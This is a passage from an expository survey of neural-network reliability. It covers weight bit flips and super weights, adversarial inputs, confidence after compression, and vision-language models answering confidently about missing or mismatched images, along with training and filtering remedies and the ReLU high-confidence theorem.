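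These results seem to contradict an earlier experiment by Qin and colleagues, cited by Hong and colleagues, in which a classifier lost no more than 5% accuracy after random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights. Part of the explanation is that flipping most bits does no serious damage. For one large model, Hong and colleagues estimate that a flip at a random position has at least a 1.32% chance of doing serious damage. But at that rate, 2,600 random flips would include about 34 damaging ones, so Qin's errors were presumably milder. The term "random faults" can therefore cover very different errors, depending on how the computer stores the weights.

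A different design can also remove much of the danger. Capping the units' activity reduced the share of vulnerable weights in one network from 47% to 3%, and storing weights at low precision reduced it from 50% to 1–2% in a small digit classifier. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps all eight exponent bits, so the same bit flip multiplies a weight by the same enormous factor. Hong and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so their results don't show how often such a flip would ruin a language model.

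Bits in memory can flip by accident, or an attacker can flip them deliberately with Rowhammer, which reads some rows of memory so often that bits change in a neighbouring row. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) studied networks that locate objects in images, as a self-driving car must. A single flipped bit could produce well over 100 false detections in an image or remove about 90% of the correct ones. Error-correcting memory repairs single flips, but according to *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), it typically can't correct several at once.

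### Super weights

A flipped bit does damage by making a weight enormous, but removing certain weights can be as destructive. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's approximately seven billion weights to zero. The model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, roughly the level of guessing, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the critical one, accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

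Yu and colleagues found that a model can lose accuracy when a single weight, which they call a super weight, is set to zero. This weight lies in an early layer and produces one exceptionally large activation, which the residual connections carry through the rest of the model. Restoring that activation while leaving the weight at zero recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the activation explains part of the effect. The models they examined had at most six such weights each.

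Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had listed. In five others, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but the evidence is weak because they chose the weights in these five models by size. Yu and colleagues had instead looked for the activation spikes that super weights cause, and had already shown that most of the largest weights can be removed without harm.

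Mixture-of-experts models, which send each fragment of text to a few specialised subnetworks, provide better evidence of a difference between designs. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a small experiment for a company blog, Wesel (2025) looked for activation spikes in several of these models and removed the weights behind them. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text. Wesel suggests that most such models spread work more evenly because their training penalises overuse of any one expert, but he did not test this explanation. Spreading work among experts still leaves some weak points. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that open models of this type commonly have a very small number of pivotal experts.

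The choice of test can also hide the damage. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Subramanian and colleagues explain that a model can still rank four fixed answers sensibly after it has lost the ability to write.

### A sound network with a faulty input

A network that survives the loss of its parts may still fail on a bad input. Suppose each of the 100 contributions in the first sum is a weight of size 0.1 multiplied by an input of +1 or −1. Random noise of size 0.4 on every input typically shifts the total by about 0.4, because most of the changes cancel. If someone instead chooses the direction of each change to favour the wrong class, the changes add up to 4, which is enough to erase the network's preference. Sharing the decision among many inputs protects the network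 against the loss of any one of them, but it also lets an attacker combine many small changes into a large one.

Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) propose treating them as external faults, alongside the internal faults that engineers had mostly studied, in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*. They trained two small networks to read house numbers, one with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and one without. Both networks tolerated random noise far better than adversarial changes of the same strength. The network without weight decay was more accurate on clean images (94% against 90%), but its performance fell more abruptly under attack.

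The network without weight decay was also easier to fool. Galloway and colleagues started from random noise and altered images until each network assigned them to a digit with full confidence. The resulting images showed visible digits for the network with weight decay but still looked mostly like noise for the other. Galloway and colleagues conclude that modern networks "may have some inherent tolerance to internal faults", but need careful design to tolerate input faults. They did not damage the networks, so the experiment shows failure on bad inputs but doesn't compare the two kinds of tolerance in one network.

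Missing evidence is a different kind of input fault, and it can occur without an attacker. Losing 35 of the 100 contributions at random would leave a total of about 2.6. But the pixels hidden by a black bar on a scan are next to one another and often carry related evidence. If all 35 hidden contributions favoured the right class, the total would fall to 0.5 and the confidence to 0.62. Experiments that remove random weights don't test the effect of losing related evidence together.

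### Whether damage shows in the confidence

Severe damage often lowers a language model's confidence in its predictions. When Lad and colleagues removed the first layer from language models, the models spread their probability over many possible continuations. Llama-7B originally completed "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold" at a probability of 81.4%. Without a single parameter, called its super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%. A program that monitored confidence would detect the drop, and anyone who read the output would notice the problem.

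Smaller losses are harder to see. Companies often compress models by pruning, which removes weights or layers, or by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Both deliberately do mild damage to the network. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a finding by Dutta and colleagues that quantisation switched 5–13.6% of answers between right and wrong even where overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. Most of these changes didn't show up in overall accuracy because gains on some questions largely offset losses on others.

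Confidence gives only partial warning of these changes. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Proskurina and colleagues that one form of 4-bit quantisation lowered confidence in the true answers and worsened calibration, mostly on questions where the original model was already unsure. Such a drop in confidence gives some warning of the damage. But *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that removing attention layers from Mistral and Llama models widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, with swings that did not consistently follow the changes in accuracy.

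*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) examined questions that a model answered correctly before compression but incorrectly afterwards. Under two methods of 2-bit quantisation, confidence in the new, wrong answers fell to nearly zero. Under a third, OmniQuant, it stayed at around 0.4. Models compressed to the same number of bits can thus differ greatly in how clearly their confidence scores reveal new errors. Expected calibration error can even improve when a model's accuracy collapses, because a model that is right 1% of the time and reports 2% confidence has an error of only 0.01.

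Recalibration repairs only part of this damage. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one constant, which makes a model more or less confident in all its predictions. As *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) points out, this can't restore distinctions between classes that pruning has removed. If pneumonia and a collapsed lung now receive the same score, their scores will still be equal after division.

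Corrupted weights could be worse than missing ones because they can make a damaged network more confident. Missing weights can reduce the total for a class, which lowers the network's confidence in that class. A flipped exponent bit in a weight can make one contribution so large that the softmax assigns a probability of almost 1 to whichever class it adds to. This follows from the softmax formula, but real networks may limit the effect, for example by capping activations.

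Engineers can test a network for damage without relying on its confidence in its ordinary answers. *Few-Shot Testing* (2024) runs a specially designed test input through networks on memristive chips, which store weights as electrical resistance, and estimates uncertainty from the output. It flagged close to 100% of the networks with flipped bits. This works because a hardware fault persists across inputs, so a known input can expose it. The test would not detect a damaged input, such as a scan with its lower third missing, because that damage is not in the network.

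## Answers given when the input is missing or degraded

The most direct way to study missing input is to remove the evidence and check whether the model's reply mentions that it is missing. Researchers have done this mainly with vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text.

### Questions without their images

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays and tissue slides to birds, circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. They sent each question, with no image attached and no further instructions, to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A reply counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions.

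The text around the question greatly affected how often the models produced mirages. Researchers who test these models often tell them to base every statement on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. With that instruction, most of the models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. A line stating that there was one attachment also raised the rates sharply. Models on public chat websites noticed missing images more often than the same models called directly by programs, presumably because of extra safeguards, but the attachment line seemed to disable these safeguards too. This is worrying for automated systems, where software may add such a line even when the file has been lost.

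The models invented specific details. Asked to count the people in a crowd, Gemini-3-Pro answered ninety-eight. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with its textbook features. Comparing the two replies exposes the invention, but someone who asks only one model once can't make that comparison.

Medical mirages tended to describe disease in Gemini-3-Pro, the only model the researchers examined for this. They asked it 200 times about each of five kinds of medical image, falsely stating each time that an image was attached. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but diseases were more common in total and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Mirages can also be falsely reassuring, as when GPT-5 reported that a non-existent chest X-ray was normal.

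The judge's rule may be too lenient because it passes any answer that expresses doubt, including one that calls a label hard to read but still gives a value for it. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) therefore scores admission and fabrication separately, using scientific figures with some elements blurred. The test includes labels that the blur erases completely, where a model should admit that it can't answer, and values that a reader can still work out from the rest of the figure, where it should try to answer.

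### Why correct answers hide the failure

A mirage, an answer about an image the model was not given, can be correct. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, once with the images and once without. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. For example, on MicroVQA, a benchmark of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the images and 43.8% without them.

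Lucky guesses explain some of this. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. Luck can't explain the MicroVQA result, because guessing among five options would give only about 20%. The wording of the questions must give away part of the answer. To test how much the wording can reveal, the researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the image-reading models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

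Someone who checks only the answers can't tell whether a model used the image. Reading the model's explanation doesn't help much, because a model without an image often describes one that would justify its answer. Suppose nine out of ten X-rays at a clinic show no fracture, and a fault stops the images from reaching the model. If the model then always reports "no fracture", it is still right 90% of the time, but it misses every fracture.

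Asadi and colleagues tried to repair three benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed about three-quarters of the questions. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images present, which is below chance. The deletion explains part of the drop, because it removes lucky guesses and keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. But the low score also suggests that the model often gave the answer the wording favoured even when it had the images.

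The researchers also compared two ways of testing GPT-5.1 without an image. They either left the image out without saying so, or told the model it was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when they asked for a guess, and on one benchmark it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects. The researchers infer that the model works in two different ways, and that a request to guess makes it more conservative and less able to use hidden patterns in the questions. The extra instruction could have lowered accuracy for other reasons, and they did not look inside the model to check. Either way, asking for a guess gives too low an estimate of how many questions a model can answer without the image, so benchmark designers who filter questions this way will keep some that they meant to remove.

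### Tests on newer models

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. They paired each question with its correct image, a wrong image from the same domain (for example, another chest X-ray), a wrong image from a different domain, and a solid black image. Their mirage rate is the share of all inputs that had a wrong or black image and that the model still answered without any sign of doubt. A quarter of the inputs had the correct image, so the rate can't exceed 75%. The models' rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%. Of the inputs with a wrong or black image, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 76% without any sign of doubt, Kimi-K3 about 92% and GPT-5.4 about 97%.

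It is unclear which versions these were, because a table of answer quality in the same paper lists Claude-Opus-4 and GPT-4.1 in place of the two commercial models. The rates also depend on the method. Miah and colleagues' figures imply that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, answered about 98% of invalid inputs without expressing doubt. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, which shares several authors with their study, reports 45% for the same model. The judge in that study received a caption of the image the model had seen, so it could avoid counting a correct description of the wrong image as a mirage. Instructing the model to answer directly also raised its rate from 45% to 90% on the study's development questions. Newer models clearly still produce mirages, but a model's rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt and judge were used.

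### What it costs a model to ignore the image

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces mirages to the way developers train these models. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The lowest average penalty available to a model that reads the image is the conditional entropy $H(A \mid Q, V)$, which is the uncertainty about the answer $A$ that remains once the question $Q$ and the image $V$ are known. A model that ignores the image can at best reach $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known:

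$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Take the question "Is there a fracture?", and suppose that the X-ray always settles the answer. A model that reads X-rays perfectly has no penalty. If 90% of the training answers are "no", a model that ignores the X-ray does best by always giving "no" a probability of 0.9. Its average penalty in bits is

$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

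The table repeats this calculation for other shares of "no".

| Share of "no" in training | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Penalty for ignoring the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits |

When the answers are predictable, a model that ignores the X-ray gets almost the same training penalty as one that reads it. Developers also usually build vision-language models on language models already very good at predicting text. The paper argues that, as a result, the combined model starts out better at using the text than the image.

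This part of the account explains why a model might neglect its images, but most models do use them to some extent, and a model that reads every image perfectly could still produce a mirage when there isn't one. If training includes no absent or mismatched images, as the paper claims, the training penalty doesn't depend on what the model does with them. The paper then assumes that the model fills the gap by averaging its answers over the images that the question makes likely:

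$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv \approx p(a \mid q, v^\star)$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for the missing image, $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is how likely each image is given the question, and $v^\star$ is the most likely image. In statistics, filling in a missing value from the available values is called imputation. The formula resembles the default assignment that supplied Lance's occupation in the gang memory. The paper's proposition assumes that models impute the missing image, but the paper does not show that they do.

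The two sides of the approximation can differ a great deal. Suppose 60% of the training images that accompany questions about moles show melanoma and 40% show harmless moles. The model gives "melanoma" a probability of 0.95 for a melanoma and 0.05 for a harmless mole. Averaging over both kinds of image gives

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59$$

whereas using only the likeliest image gives 0.95. If the model averaged, its confidence would fall well below the usual level, and a program could detect the drop. If it used only the likeliest image, its confidence would be the same as for a real melanoma. A model that writes a description before its diagnosis could move from one to the other. It might start undecided and happen to write "irregular border". Once fed back in, those words make "melanoma" far more likely. This would fit the results from Gemini-3-Pro, which gave a range of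 diagnoses over 200 runs, but it is only one possible explanation.

The example also shows how imputation could produce a bias towards disease. Far fewer than 60% of the moles that people ask about are melanomas, but people tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy. If the paper's assumption is right, a mirage reflects the images in the training data, which can differ greatly from the patients in a clinic.

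Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that imputation may describe only some mirages. Based on differences between benchmarks, they hypothesize that a model sometimes builds a false image internally and sometimes answers from the question's wording without representing an image at all. If so, cleaning up the wording of questions would address only the second kind of mirage.

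### Training on blank and wrong images

If models produce mirages because their training data contains no invalid images, developers can add some. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* does this with a two-stage method called TIDE. The first stage trains the part of the model that passes image information to the language model, so that a question matches its own image better than four wrong ones. The second presents each training question four times: with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from a different domain. The target is the usual answer for the correct image and, for the other three, a sentence that declines to answer and gives the reason.

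The researchers applied TIDE to ten models in 15 training runs, repeating some models with different random starting points. They tested each on 1,000 new questions. The mirage rate on invalid inputs fell in every run, from a range of 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% afterwards. The true rates are probably lower, since a comparison with human labels showed that the judge called too many replies mirages. On the MMStar benchmark, where the researchers chose the wrong images by another method, one model's mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and its accuracy hardly changed.

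The average results for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the remaining mirages are.

| Image shown | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different domain | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image from the right domain, and all 15 runs showed this pattern. These images are harder to detect than blank ones, which a model can recognise without reading the question. To recognise that a chest X-ray belongs to a different question, the model must compare the details of both, and chest X-rays look much alike. Two annotators also found these cases harder, disagreeing on 46 of 140 replies to same-domain images, compared with 13 of 140 replies to blank ones. Missing these mismatches is a serious problem for hospitals,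 because an X-ray filed under the wrong patient's name is this kind of input.

The four runs also declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid questions (false abstentions), and the runs with the fewest mirages declined the most. The trade-off was worse in another model, InternVL3-8B, where one run reduced mirages to 2.9% but declined 44.3% of valid questions. Developers can shift the balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. On the development questions, this reduced false abstentions in one Qwen run from 29.2% to 10.0%, with mirages at 10.3%.

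The mathematical guarantee in the paper does not cover this procedure. Its main theorem concerns a first stage that compares how much each image raises the probability of the correct answer:

$$\log p(a \mid q, v) - \log p(a \mid q, \varnothing)$$

The theorem concerns a penalty that rewards a higher score for the correct image. A model that ignores images can't be optimal under this penalty because it gives every image the same score. But the first stage behind the reported results compares representations of the question and the image and doesn't use the answer. The researchers trained the theorem's version only as a diagnostic, and it left mirages near their original level. The stage they used instead raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6% on its own. The reduction in mirages therefore comes from the second stage, which the theorem doesn't address.

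Further experiments on the same model support the claim about missing examples more directly. Further training on valid images alone raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding blank images to the training eliminated mirages on blank images but left the rate at 91.6% on wrong images. Training the model to refuse unanswerable text questions about a valid image left the overall rate at 77.3%. Training on all four kinds of input lowered it to 6.1%. A model that has learned to decline in one situation may therefore still answer in a slightly different one.

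One result suggested that the training generalized. When the researchers blurred valid images, a model trained only with the second stage declined a growing share of them, from 22.2% to 74.8%, although its training did not include deliberate blurring. How many of these refusals were justified depends on how many of the blurred images still showed the answer.

### Filters in front of the model

Developers can also check each image before the model answers, without changing the model. Miah and colleagues built a filter that uses CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text. CLIP processes an image in small patches over many layers, and the filter measures how well the best-matching patches fit the question at each layer. The match usually improves in the later layers if the image is relevant and tends to stay flat if it isn't. With fixed thresholds and a simple check for blank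 images, the filter let through about 10% of invalid inputs and correctly classified 83.5% of all inputs as relevant, irrelevant or blank.

It had the same weakness as the trained models. On ReXVQA, it could not tell the correct chest X-ray from a wrong one better than chance. A hospital would do better to have an ordinary program compare the patient number in the image file with the one on the request.

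*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compared its training method with a similar filter built on SigLIP, another image-matching network. On the development questions, both reduced mirages to 6.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the filter caused slightly fewer false abstentions (25.8% against 29.2%). Unlike a filter, which can only block answers, training can also change them, and the trained model answered more valid questions correctly (45.4% against 38.4%).

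### Images that get worse by degrees

If a patient moves during a scan or the camera is cheap, the image can be degraded but still contain some of the evidence. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) tested 40 medical vision-language models on images with realistic faults at several levels of severity. As the images got worse, accuracy declined, but the models' confidence stayed high or rose. The researchers call this the AI Dunning-Kruger effect, after the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability.

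Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, point out that this confidence measures how often a model's repeated answers agree. A model that picks option B for every image will give answers that agree perfectly, so high agreement on a ruined image could come from a tendency to pick the same option as easily as from a misreading of the image.

Hao and Floresca instead followed individual cases as the image deteriorated. They began with questions that a model answered correctly and with little uncertainty when the image was clean, then added noise or blur in steps until the image was solid black. Every question let the model abstain. They started with three models, but only MedGemma, which was built for medicine, gave enough correct answers to follow. LLaVA-Med chose the same letter for almost every image in most of the tests. Ovis abstained on nearly everything in two sets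 of images and chose the same letter for every image in the third.

Hao and Floresca count an answer as confident when MedGemma concentrated its probability on a single option. For each set of images, they looked for the point where the model's confident correct answers became no more common than correct answers from a fixed guess. They call every answer at that point a mirage, whether right or wrong. The table gives their results as shares of all the cases they followed.

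| Images | Fault | Answered ("mirage") | Wrong | Wrong and confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | Noise | 64.8% | 37.9% | 16.8% |
| Eye photographs | Blur | 16.0% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Skin lesions | Noise | 100% | 63.6% | 9.0% |
| Skin lesions | Blur | 100% | 65.0% | 17.1% |
| Radiology, yes/no | Noise | 84.4% | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Radiology, yes/no | Blur | 86.7% | 19.5% | 8.6% |

The mirage rates include correct answers, which makes them much harder to compare with those of Asadi and colleagues. MedGemma still answered 84.4% of the questions about the noisy radiology images, but only 17.2% of all its replies were wrong. Those images still contained some evidence, and many of the correct answers may have been based on it. The last column is a closer measure of silent failure. Its figures are lower because MedGemma spread its probability more widely on most of its wrong answers,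 so its confidence gave some warning. That warning weakened as the damage increased, and 78.5% of the wrong answers on blurred skin images beyond the threshold were confident.

The tests with solid black images show that a model can answer correctly without any visual evidence. MedGemma answered 37 of the 128 radiology questions correctly at every noise level and on the black image, and the correct answer to 34 of those was "no". In the skin lesion test, it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, for all 346 black images, so its diagnosis was correct for every patient who had the condition.

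Given 256 black images as eye photographs, MedGemma abstained on all of them when the answer options were in their original order, but on none when Hao and Floresca reversed the order so that abstaining came first. The position of an option should not affect the answer of a model that has recognised a black image. A developer who tested only the original order would have wrongly concluded that MedGemma was safe on this task.

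A sharp image can also lack an essential part. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) shows models a familiar object with one component removed, and ten models tended to report the component as present. One model cropped a picture of an aeroplane to look for its horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The crop clearly showed that the stabiliser was missing, but the model attributed this to a cropping mistake. The evidence was available, so the correct reply was "it is missing" rather than "I can't tell". The expectation that aeroplanes have stabilisers outweighed what the picture showed, much as the reading model settled on E in a string that should have contained F.

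### Whether the missing evidence registers

These results support the claim that a model's answer often does not indicate what the model filled in. They do not show whether the gap in the input has no usable effect inside the model or has one that does not change the answer. If there is such an effect, developers could detect it and use it to withhold the answer. *To See or To Please* (2026) describes a way to distinguish these possibilities by asking the same question with the original image, a black one, random noise and an unrelated picture, and scoring what the model perceives separately from whether its answer agrees with that perception.

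Miah and colleagues had each model classify the image as relevant, irrelevant or blank before answering. Without this step, Claude Opus 4.8 had answered about 76% of the invalid inputs with no sign of doubt, but when asked to classify the images, it labelled only about 15% of them as relevant. The corresponding figures were 97% and 24% for GPT-5.4, and 92% and 16% for Kimi-K3. These models could evidently recognise most invalid images but usually did not mention the problem unless asked. The request to classify may also have prompted a comparison that the models would not otherwise have made, in which case the information was available but unused. Some smaller models did no better when asked. BLIP2-OPT-2.7B classified every image as relevant, including the black ones.

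Researchers can also look for the information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. They often evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example of one kind scores higher than a random example of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe that Miah and colleagues tested separated relevant from irrelevant images with an AUROC of 0.903. They also measured how much the meaning of the model's answers varied across repeated samples, which gave an AUROC of only 0.606. The internal activity therefore held much more information about the mismatch than the variation in the answers did. But a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the model was close to declining to answer.

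Ben-Levi and colleagues used probes on two open models to look for mirages in answers to questions that did have an image. They counted an answer as mirage-like if the model gave almost the same reply without the image. With reworded versions of the same question, a linear probe identified such answers 72% of the time in one model and 61% in the other, where chance was 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the reply reached 65% and 52%, so the internal activity added a little. Probes that compared activity with and without the image reached 92% and 77%, but part of that advantage arises because the label depends on whether the two replies match, and the researchers took much of the activity from the replies themselves.

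Hao and Floresca trained probes on MedGemma's internal activity just before it began its reply, and these separated the cases it answered from those where it abstained with an AUROC of 0.895–0.994. But they trained the probes to predict whether MedGemma would answer, not whether the image still held enough evidence, so a probe could score perfectly even when the answers were unjustified. Activity from the clean image also predicted the later choice, with an AUROC of 0.713–0.825, so the probes partly picked up features of a case that were present before any evidence was lost. They could not run the probe on skin lesions, where MedGemma almost never abstained and a warning would have been most useful.

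Whether a model detects a problem with its input therefore depends on the kind of problem. Larger models usually detect a blank or plainly irrelevant image but don't mention it, and this omission is fairly easy to correct by asking or by training. Models often seem not to detect a wrong image from the right domain, since they still accepted about a quarter of such images after training aimed at this error. Images that have lost only part of their evidence fall in between. MedGemma's confidence dropped on many of its wrong answers, but a system that relied on that drop to catch errors would still have passed a confident wrong diagnosis for about one in six of the noisy eye photographs.

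## Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

MedGemma's confidence fell on many of the degraded images it got wrong, but the way a classifier computes confidence does not guarantee this. Softmax confidence only compares the listed classes with one another, so it does not measure whether the input resembles anything in the training data. The underlying premise is that every input will come from the same distribution as the training examples. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

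For two classes whose scores differ by $g$, the confidence in the leading class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Suppose a program tells sparrows from pigeons by weight alone, and the gap in favour of "pigeon" grows by 0.02 for every gram above 165. A 300-gram pigeon has a gap of 2.7, which gives a confidence of 94%. A 100-kilogram ostrich has a gap of nearly 2,000, so the program calls it a pigeon with more confidence than it gives to real pigeons. This happens because the formula treats a greater distance above the dividing line as stronger evidence for "pigeon".

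### The theorem for ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that the same thing happens in a large class of neural networks. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem covers networks built from these units, including those with convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling.

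While each unit stays on the same side of zero, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed offsets, so its scores are an affine function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$. When a unit switches on or off, $V$ and $a$ change. The units have finitely many on/off combinations, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Each region is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two points in the region stays inside it.

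Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves away from the origin along a straight ray. Once the ray has left a convex region it can't re-enter, and there are only finitely many regions, so it must eventually reach one that it never leaves. There, the gap between the scores of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

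where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$. The offsets stay the same while the first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The class with the largest $v \cdot x$ therefore pulls away from all the others, and its probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires that $V$ has no two identical rows in any region, because two classes with the same row would keep a constant gap between their logits. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. If a region violates it, the theorem fails only for inputs in that region. The proof also excludes inputs for which two classes tie exactly for the largest $v \cdot x$, which is why the theorem applies to "almost" every input.

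Confidence rises quickly as an input is scaled up. Suppose two classes have equal offsets and the input is already in its final linear region. A logit gap of 0.5 gives a confidence of 62%. Multiplying the input by 10 raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%. Multiplying the original input by 20 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, although the larger input contains no more evidence for either class.

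### Units that respond only near the training data

The growth comes from the way a ReLU responds. Once an input is on the unit's positive side, moving it further in that direction makes the response stronger. A radial basis function (RBF) network uses units that do the opposite. Each is centred on a training example $x_l$, and its response fades with distance:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

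Far from every training example, all the scores are close to zero. The gaps between them vanish too, so the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also calculate how far is far enough. Every probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

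where $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, each class has a probability between 9% and 11% once $r$ exceeds about 2.6. For comparison, a single unit's response falls to 37% of its peak at a distance of 1. Hein and colleagues describe finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem.

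### Bounded pixels and normalised layers

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so an ordinary image can't be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, but they tested whether scaling could still produce high confidence. They scaled up images of random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits. They then forced the pixel values back into the allowed range. For each of the four networks, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

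These were extreme images that no camera would produce. On photographs of house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 80%, compared with 95% on its own test images. That is clearly lower, but still very high for a network with no class for house numbers.

A table of measurements may have no such ceiling. If someone enters a drug level in the wrong unit, one value in a patient's record can be a thousand times too large. Unless the software rejects or caps it, the network receives an input close to the kind the theorem describes.

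Many networks also contain layers that limit their activity. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activity to a fixed average and spread, separately for each input. If it comes straight after a first layer with no offsets, multiplying the input by 20 has no effect on anything later in the network, so a gap of 0.5 stays at 0.5. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalisation keeps the scores bounded and so rules out arbitrarily high confidence. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, does not rule it out, because it keeps the scores bounded only on the training set and a test input can lie arbitrarily far outside that set.

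*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that an infinitely wide network that predicts a number, has one layer-normalised layer and is trained to convergence has a bounded expected output for any input. Without such a layer, some training sets make the output of a comparable network grow without limit. In small experiments with ordinary networks, those without layer normalisation continued the trend they had learned at the edge of the training data, while those with it soon levelled off. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that the guarantee depends on training as well as design, because some of the weights that fit the training data equally well produce arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation.

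The ReLU proof doesn't cover transformers, because their attention layers multiply activations together and so aren't piecewise affine. Transformers also normally contain layer normalisation or a close variant, which can bound the scores. But even a maximum gap of 10 between scores allows a confidence of 99.995%, and an input can be unfamiliar without being large.

### Why temperature scaling does not help

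Temperature scaling can't fix this problem, because dividing the logit gap by a constant $T$ doesn't stop it from growing without limit. With $T = 5$, a gap of 10 becomes 2, and the confidence falls from 99.995% to 88%. Multiplying the input by another factor of five brings the confidence back to 99.995%.

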